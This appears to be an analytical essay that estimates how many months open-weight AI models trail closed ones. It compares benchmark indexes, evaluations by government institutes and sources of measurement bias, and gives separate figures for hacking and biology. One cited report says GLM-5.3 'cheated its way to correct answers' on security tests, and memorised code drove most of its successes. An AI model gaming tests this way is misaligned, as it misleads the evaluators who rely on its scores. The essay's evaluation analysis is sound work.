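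CAISI estimated the lag by fitting straight lines through the records of American and Chinese models, and found that the American line led by about eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked level with closed models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure.

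Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model level with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, a lag of 187 days, or just over six months. This lag isn't directly comparable with the eight months measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI tested the two models on different sets of areas. The DeepSeek tests covered five areas, including abstract reasoning, where closed models had a large lead on ARC-AGI-2. The GLM-5.2 tests covered only four areas and left out abstract reasoning.

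Some of the remaining tests also barely distinguished the models. Every model in CAISI's table scored 95% or higher on all three mathematics benchmarks, and on one of them GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Claude Mythos Preview 95.0%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The measured lag therefore depends mostly on the few tests that still separate the models.

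CAISI also tested Kimi K3 in July with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking skills. AISI estimated that slightly earlier open-weight models were four to seven months behind in that area, according to Import AI (2026).

### The length of tasks a model can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time. It measures task length by timing skilled people on a range of tasks. Time horizons are given in minutes or hours and, unlike percentage scores, have no maximum.

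Mozilla fitted growth trends to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, with the time horizon doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models. Mozilla calls the calculation a "simplified reproduction", and its summary does not list the models or the period used to estimate the doubling times. A horizon that doubles every 5.5 months grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 in 4.4 months, which is exactly the ratio of task lengths that Mozilla reports alongside the lag. The ratio and the lag are therefore the same measurement expressed in two ways, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

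Mozilla does not calculate the future and past lags that its two doubling times imply. Open-weight models are 0.8 doublings behind and double every 3.9 months, so they would reach the present closed level in 3.1 months. They gain on closed models by 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 doublings a month, so they would catch up in 11 months. Extended backwards, the same trends imply a lag of over nine months a year before the report, and about a year in January 2025. Other methods give a much shorter lag for that date, including 130 days on Raschka's index, and the WeirdML team found that the lag has grown since then. The two trends are therefore unlikely to hold for the whole period, which makes the doubling times a poor basis for a forecast.

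METR's results for open-weight models are also sparse. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* noted that the last Chinese model METR had tested was Kimi K2, in November 2025. Its time horizon was 58 minutes under METR's older method, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That single direct comparison gives a lag of more than eight months, nearly twice Mozilla's figure.

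### Figures that include Kimi K3.1 Pro

Estimates based on Artificial Analysis's indexes include the newest open-weight leader. Raschka estimated that it was 93 days behind on the Progress Index on 3 December. Gaps on the company's Intelligence Index have been published for longer, but mostly in points rather than time.

At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on its index. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) converted index scores into time lags by finding the first closed model to reach each open-weight model's score. GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. Using one version of the index for all dates keeps the scores comparable, but the 2026 tests are so hard that models from 2023 score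 too low to be ranked reliably.

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's tests, and 60% of its weight now comes from tests with private tasks or withheld answers. The gap went from 3 points to 12 that day, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that the best downloadable models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both scored 32. Counting only downloadable models, the gap was therefore 26 points, and it fell to 12 when Moonshot released the weights eight days later. In early December it was still 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

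### The estimates by date

Only a few of these estimates cover the same model. At its release in June, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index and about six months behind on CAISI's tests.

The table lists the estimates by date. Each lag for a single model is as of that model's release, except Raschka's, which is as of 3 December.

| Date | Source | Measure | Lag or score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
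| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average over scores since 2023 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3); 7 points |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, Chinese models against American ones | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| 30 April 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index | 6 points |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | 16 benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | ECI, average over days | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule; 8 points |
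| Mid-2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Threshold timing, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Mid-2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Threshold timing, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | 15 benchmarks, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | ECI, fitted trend lines, Kimi K3 | 6.1 months |
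| September 2026 | Mozilla | Trends in METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| 1 September 2026 | Mozilla, from Epoch's data | ECI | 5 points |
| 27 October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index, new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 points |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days, or 3.1 months |

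## Why careful estimates of the gap disagree

The two estimates of GLM-5.2's lag differ by almost three months. Both can be right, because the teams ran different tests in different ways. Readers can usually tell whether a given choice makes the gap look larger or smaller, and the table shows the direction for nine sources of bias. The true gap here is the one evaluators would find if they ran the best open-weight and closed models at full strength on new tasks of the kind being forecast.

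| Source of bias | Measured gap looks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards public benchmarks | Smaller, if open-weight developers do it more | Add private or newly written tests |
| Leaked test items | Smaller if open-weight developers saw them, larger if closed developers did | Find out who has had access to the tasks |
| Self-reported scores | Smaller when the open-weight developer picks the tests | Use one independent evaluator for every model |
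| Saturated tests | Smaller | Drop tests that no longer separate the best models |
| Outside hosts that serve open-weight models badly | Larger | Run the weights oneself and reproduce a published score |
| Weak elicitation | Larger if it handicaps the open-weight model, smaller if it handicaps the closed one | Give every model its recommended settings and the same budget |
| First-crossing luck | Larger, if evaluators test more closed models | Repeat runs and require a clear margin |
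| An index's choice and weighting of tasks | Either | Compare indexes with different contents |
| Closed models not yet released | Smaller | Add the delay before release, where anyone knows it |

### Public and private tests

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes two software benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified is a public set of 489 real problems from popular GitHub repositories for the model to fix. PortBench is CAISI's private test of rewriting programs. Both scores are percentages of test cases passed. The last row below shows a small, cheap closed model from OpenAI and comes from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

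| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 14 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 38 on the private PortBench. Part of that difference arises because scores bunch together near the top of a scale. Measured in odds, Mythos Preview's advantage was 2.8 to 1 on the public test and 5.6 to 1 on the private one, so the private gap was about twice as large, compared with nearly three times in points.

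Training towards public benchmarks may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues point out that developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and train on those, without needing the test questions. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American ones, because keeping up on benchmarks helps them raise money and win users. The WeirdML team suspects that such training explains the longer lag it found on private benchmarks. It expects the lag on real work to be longer still, since developers also train on the kinds of task that make good benchmarks.

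GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same pair of scores as GLM-5.2, which is a reason for caution. If Z.ai had trained towards SWE-Bench Verified much harder than OpenAI did, GPT-5.4 mini should have beaten GLM-5.2 on PortBench, but it didn't. The order of the closed models also changes between the tests. GPT-5.5 is six points behind Opus 4.8 on the public test and 17 ahead on the private one. The two benchmarks evidently measure somewhat different skills, and PortBench spreads models further apart regardless of who made them. Not every private test shows a wide gap. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a wholly private set of office tasks, with 1,543 points to Fable 5's 1,574.

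Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI tasks off the internet, but to test a closed model it has to send them to the developer's servers. Open-weight models usually run on servers their developers don't control. Any leak of this sort would raise closed models' scores and make the lag look longer. *How far behind are open models?* notes both problems, which affect four of the eight private benchmarks behind its estimate of an eight-to-ten-month lag.

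Self-reported scores tend to understate the gap. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would put it three weeks to two months behind on coding. CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI did reproduce Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks and DeepSeek's on one, but a developer can report accurate scores and still give a flattering picture, because it chooses which results to publish.

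### Tests that models have outgrown

When the best models all score close to the maximum on a test, their scores are nearly tied whatever the real difference between them. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, from its Intelligence Index for this reason and replaced three other tests with harder versions. GPT-5.5 had led Kimi K2.6 by 60 to 54 on the old version of the index, and it led by 55 to 43 on the new one. The gap doubled from 6 points to 12 although neither model had changed. The October revision had a similar effect, widening a gap of 3 points to 12. It added newer and harder tests as well as private ones, so private testing alone can't account for the wider gap.

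Scores from different versions therefore don't belong in the same series. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists it at 44 on the later version 4.3.2. Raschka (2026) stores the date of each data download with the scores to avoid mixing versions. Small revisions matter much less. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade some of the answers in August, most scores moved by less than a point and the largest rise was 2.7.

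To avoid saturated benchmarks, Cloutier and colleagues split the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test the models of each era on benchmarks from that era. They find that in each era, open-weight models matched the first leading closed model in about half the time it took in the previous era. An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The WeirdML team, by contrast, found that the lag has grown since January 2025.

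One reason is that Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models took to catch up with the model that opened each era, so their trend leaves out the lag behind the stronger closed models that followed. They also chose their benchmarks by "personal taste and popularity". The halving they report is fragile because GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests than Opus 4.5, and open-weight models needed six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is well over half of 8.5 months. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend.

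### How evaluators run the models

Some companies that host open-weight models make them perform worse by compressing the weights to save money, capping the length of answers or introducing bugs. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured this by comparing commercial hosts with a reference, the official weights running on its own servers. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut the model off before it had finished reasoning, and the worst got half the reference score or less on a set of hard expert questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of using software tools, against 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so the loss depends on the model.

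This bias affects private benchmarks most, because their owners don't want to send secret tasks to a Chinese developer's own service and often use outside hosts that promise not to keep the data. Some of the difference between the lags on private and public tests may therefore come from poor hosting. Epoch AI's data also include runs of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 through the host Fireworks. CAISI avoids the problem by running the weights itself, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to serve to its own customers.

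Estimates of the gap depend partly on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt on the mathematics tests. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower, so an evaluator who left it out would have found a larger gap. CAISI also tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. That suits a measure of maximum capability, but ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards and would find a smaller gap on any task those safeguards block.

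Estimates of the gap also depend on how much computation the models use. On the October version of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, between the two. scaling01 thinks that evaluators rarely have the money and time to get the most out of any model, and that this hides some of the closed models' lead.

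When two groups of models are equally able, the group with more models is more likely to reach a threshold first by luck. Suppose that five closed models and two open-weight models all have a true score of 70%, and that each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, as CAISI's SWE-Bench Verified score for GLM-5.2 does. The highest of the five closed scores will average about 72.3%, and the higher of the two open-weight scores about 71.1%. The closed record would then be about a point higher despite equal ability, and a closed model would probably be the first to reach a 72% threshold. Requiring a statistically clear lead removes this advantage but can overcorrect. In Edwards and Emberson's analysis, such a rule cut the average lag from six months to four.

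### Kimi K3 and the choice of tasks

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third on its Intelligence Index on 17 July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3's lag was more than three months longer on the ECI than on that index. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 led every model at building web pages but solved only about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, where some closed models solve close to 90%.

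The index figures differ mainly because the indexes contain different tasks. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 is good at, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index. scaling01 prefers the ECI because its benchmarks are weighted by a statistical model rather than by an editor, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks. scaling01's ECI score for Kimi K3 was based mostly on mathematics, science questions, factual recall and chess puzzles, and included two agent tests, so it emphasized areas where Kimi K3 is weak.

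scaling01 used the usually close agreement between the two indexes to predict an ECI score of 158.3 for Kimi K3, but its actual results gave 155.5. On Epoch AI's scale, 158.3 lies between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released together 84 days before Kimi K3. A model with that score would have been 2.8 months behind, so unusually weak results on the ECI's tests account for roughly two months of the lag. The prediction's 80% interval, 154.5 to 162.0, includes the actual score, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

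How long open-weight models took to match a given closed release also depends on the test. They matched o1-preview after 4.3 months on several benchmarks, but after 8.5 months on Cloutier and colleagues' composite. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that they had still not matched the o1 models on WeirdML's unusual coding tasks after 11 months. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap as a single number because it doesn't show which capabilities the models cover.

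Unreleased models also complicate the Kimi K3 case. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models while the legal position of models with dangerous capabilities was uncertain. Cloutier and colleagues answer that such delays are not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and if Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, Fable 5 followed 114 days later. Based on those two cases, measuring the lag from the end of training instead of from release would add about seven months in 2023 and under four in 2026. By that measure, the gap would have shrunk faster than it did by release dates.

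### The dispute over CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation

Critics of CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind objected that the gap was widest on tests that CAISI had built or that outsiders could not run. They added that an American agency had an interest in the result, and that a Chinese evaluator might have chosen tests that showed the opposite. Their suspicion has some basis, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and when it published an earlier DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, NIST quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

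CAISI's main answer is that it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing any results. That means it couldn't have dropped tests that DeepSeek did well on, but the set could still have favored American models from the start. The charge of secrecy is only partly right, because PortBench is the only one of the nine benchmarks that CAISI both wrote and keeps private. Its hacking test, CTF-Archive, is public, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-2. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report gives a short one. Publishing the tasks would spoil the test, so outsiders have to trust CAISI on that benchmark.

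CAISI's weighting is more open to criticism. CAISI gave equal weight to five areas, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2). Each of those tests therefore counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. They also had two of the widest gaps, with GPT-5.5 ahead by 39 points on CTF-Archive and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's CTF-Archive score from a sample of the tasks.

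Little evidence suggests that CAISI ran the tests unfairly. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* noted that the official ARC-AGI-2 scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were 85% and about 69%, while CAISI reported 79% and 63%, partly because it averages the tasks differently. An evaluator biased toward American models would be unlikely to report lower scores for them. The WeirdML team, which is independent of the government, also found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, although both sets of tests include ARC-AGI-2. Eight months is a fair estimate for a mixture of tasks that includes abstract puzzles, but probably too long for a buyer who mainly wants ordinary coding.

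### Scores and real use

Lambert claims that closed models have tended to be more robust and more generally useful than open-weight models with similar benchmark scores. He expects this to matter most when one person keeps giving a model new kinds of problems, as office workers do with an assistant. If he is right, even a well-run benchmark understates the gap.

Cloutier and colleagues provide some evidence that benchmark scores don't always match users' preferences. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own composite, yet the staff at SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work and to Anthropic having built better software around its model, which has nothing to do with the weights. The same mismatch occurs between closed models, as GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on their tests, but users had a better experience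 with Opus 4.5.

Usage figures are harder to interpret. PodRocket describes a test Lambert proposed that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 became so useful in the coding tool Claude Code in December 2025 that its use took off, and an open-weight model that reached the same level at a low price should cause a similar surge. None had done so five to six months later. By August, however, Cloutier and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding tasks. The host Fireworks was by then processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid service at the end of March. Some of that growth reflects low prices, so it doesn't show the models are equally good.

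User votes are evidence against Lambert's claim. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 for general text on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. But Arena's users judge single answers, while Lambert's argument is about long and varied work. The claim is plausible and has moderate support, mostly from heavy users' impressions. A better test would have people do their normal work with both models through the same software, without knowing which was which.

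### Reporting a range

For one open-weight model on one date, a forecaster should report both the shortest lag on a broad index and the longest lag from an independent evaluator whose tests include private ones, defining lag the same way for both. The forecaster should leave out estimates that rest on scores the developer chose or on unchecked hosts. A result from a single benchmark needs a wider margin, as CAISI gave Kimi K3's hacking score. It is better not to average the two lags, because the midpoint would not describe any actual set of tasks. Readers with a particular use in mind can choose the lag measured on tasks closer to that use.

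For GLM-5.2 at its release, the rule gives a lag of 3.4 months on the Intelligence Index and just over six on CAISI's tests. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka's 93 days on 3 December can serve as the lower figure, but the upper one has to be estimated. GLM-5.2's lag was about 1.8 times as long on CAISI's tests as on the index, and the WeirdML team also found a ratio of about 1.8 between lags on private and public tests. Applying that ratio to 93 days gives a provisional range of three to five and a half months. In a podcast in early December, Lambert put the best Chinese models four to six months behind, "depending how you measure", according to Interconnects.

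## Measuring the gap in cyber and biological capabilities

A general index averages many skills, but a safety plan usually concerns one or two of them, and the lag in those can be shorter or longer than the general figure. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability, but in hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Defenders who had planned on the general lag would have overestimated the time they had by two months. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it, but much further behind on tests of hacking.

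One reason is that developers choose what to train for. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak because of its training data. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs, as a US official has alleged, those outputs would have contained little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is speculative, and Moonshot may have put its effort elsewhere.

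Averages also don't show whether a model has crossed an important threshold. A model that can complete a network attack without help poses a different risk from one that gets halfway and stops, even if their index scores differ by only a few points.

### The UK's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most detailed public study of the lag in cyber capabilities. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways.

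AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, each testing one security skill. It chose them from a suite of 96 so that it could compare the results with older ones. Eighteen of the tasks need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Import AI places it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and matching it to GPT-5 instead would give a gap of eight months.

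AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when new.

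AISI's headline estimate is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 fits this estimate, with a lag of four months on narrow tasks and nearly seven on the cyber range. The estimate is too short for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the range, where the lag must be more than seven months. The evidence that the lag has shrunk comes mainly from the narrow tasks, since a seven-month lag on the range would fall within the earlier 6 to 10 months. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. It adds that when a run stalls, it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

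The open-weight models may be slightly better than these results suggest, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them and rented them from outside hosts, some of which serve models badly. Real networks would be harder for every model, because the range has no defenders and nothing happens when a model sets off an alarm.

A separate study, summarised in a newsletter that 4o4-ai republished, gives a similar figure using a different method. Its researchers built 291 tasks, had ten security professionals calibrate estimates of how long each would take a person, and compared the models' time horizons, as METR does. By this measure, GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

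All the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If open-weight models kept improving at their old pace, the cyber lag should therefore have grown after April.

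### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 after the April jump

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July, was an early test of that. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for progress towards a working attack on each flaw, and the final level of credit is for taking full control.

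| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model took full control, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The assessment doesn't convert the 44-point score gap into months, but earlier results give a minimum lag. In CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on the same benchmark, so closed models had passed Kimi K3's level by 7 April. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 111 days later, so the lag was at least 3.6 months. The two reports are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one and 24.4% in the other, but that three-point difference is much smaller than the 25-point gap between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.

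The range suggests a shorter lag if one counts completions instead of average steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Within four months, the open-weight model Kimi K3 also finished it, in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models finished it six or seven times in ten. Defenders concerned with whether an attack is possible at all would use the first completion to measure the lag, while those concerned with how often attacks will succeed would wait for similar success rates.

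Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a month after Kimi K3's weights came out, and it scored much higher on ExploitBench. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4%, only three points below CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview, though different evaluators ran the two tests. In an outside evaluation, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

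Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in a report for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) describes the result as a near match in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, because it sells closed models and was explaining why it had restricted one of them.

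Epoch AI's figure is less generous. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry and Jaeho Lee, 16 October) ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on the Cyber ECI, Epoch's capabilities index for security tests, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Which closed model that points to depends on the starting date. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in late August gives around February, when Opus 4.6 came out. Counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the release of Mythos Preview. Only the count from mid-October would agree with Anthropic's comparison.

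The lag is even longer on long tasks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight and a half months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

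Irregular also found that models can succeed on tests that use open-source code partly by remembering the code from training. In a separate test of finding planted flaws, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that the researchers examined. Closed models also use remembered code. If one developer trained on more of the relevant code than another, the measured gap between their models would be off by an unknown amount. Cutting off internet access during the test doesn't help, because the model has already memorised the code.

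### What the tests cost to run

AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed price ÷ open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full run on The Last Ones | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
| One full run on The Last Ones | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| A task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
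| A task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

The costs per task cover only the easier tasks, those that both models solved every time. A cheap run on the range is also poor value if it stops early, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's did. AISI's actual costs may have differed from those in the table because it did not use the developers' own services to run the open-weight models.

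Low prices can still shorten the lag. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is limited by money and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At Kimi K3's rate of one in ten, nine attempts give a 61% chance, about the same as one attempt by a closed model with a 60% success rate. One success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of p, and on a real network eight failures would probably alert someone. But for any attacker who can afford to keep trying, the lag will be shorter than the one measured at equal token budgets.

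In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) put the computing cost of each successful GLM-5.3 attack on Firefox at about $1,000. Their total spending on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment, was more than $100,000, or over $16,000 for each of the six versions attacked. They spent about the same on Google Chrome and failed. A newcomer would have to invest something closer to the $100,000 total before the first success, while a repeat attacker would pay closer to $1,000 per success.

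### Release dates when closed models are restricted

All these lags start from the date a closed developer released a model, which used to be roughly when anyone could use it. Since April 2026, the public has often been unable to use a new model's hacking capabilities, because Mythos Preview was never publicly released and Fable 5 routes security requests to a weaker model. AISI and CAISI turn off such safeguards for their tests, so their scores measure capabilities that the public cannot access.

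If GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview, its lag is 185 days from the date when Anthropic had an early version in internal use, 143 days from the limited release, and 80 days from the general release of Fable 5. None of these lags applies to ordinary attackers, who gained the ability when GLM-5.3's weights were released. Readers told that GLM-5.3 was five months behind might assume that such a model had been publicly available for five months, but only vetted users had access for that long.

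Those vetted users gained time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders outside the programme had much less time to prepare, if any.

Holding back a closed model also shortens any lag measured from its public release. Testing only public versions can similarly make the gap look smaller. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But a tester using the public Fable 5 may have been scoring a weaker fallback model on some of the tasks.

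A forecast about a dangerous ability therefore needs two starting dates: when a closed model first showed the ability with its safeguards off, and when the public could first use a closed model for it. It also needs a test that is still hard for the best closed models. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, again with safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An open-weight model that reliably finished The Last Ones today would still need to solve Zero Energy to match the Astra models.

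### Biology

The lag has been measured publicly far less in biology than in hacking. The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from the safety nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This estimate is imprecise, covers only one model, and doesn't separate biology from cyber.

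Evaluators have measured the biological ability of leading models in some depth. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on it. Models first beat them in early 2024 and have since exceeded their score by up to 60%. AISI also has models write laboratory protocols, which graders score from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks an essential component. Models began writing feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible. In another experiment, people without a science background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who used only the internet.

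These results track the best model of each period, so they show when closed models reached each capability level but not when open-weight models did. The same report puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but that figure comes from outside data on general performance. If AISI published the date when an open-weight model first beat the PhD baseline, the time from early 2024 to that date would measure the lag directly.

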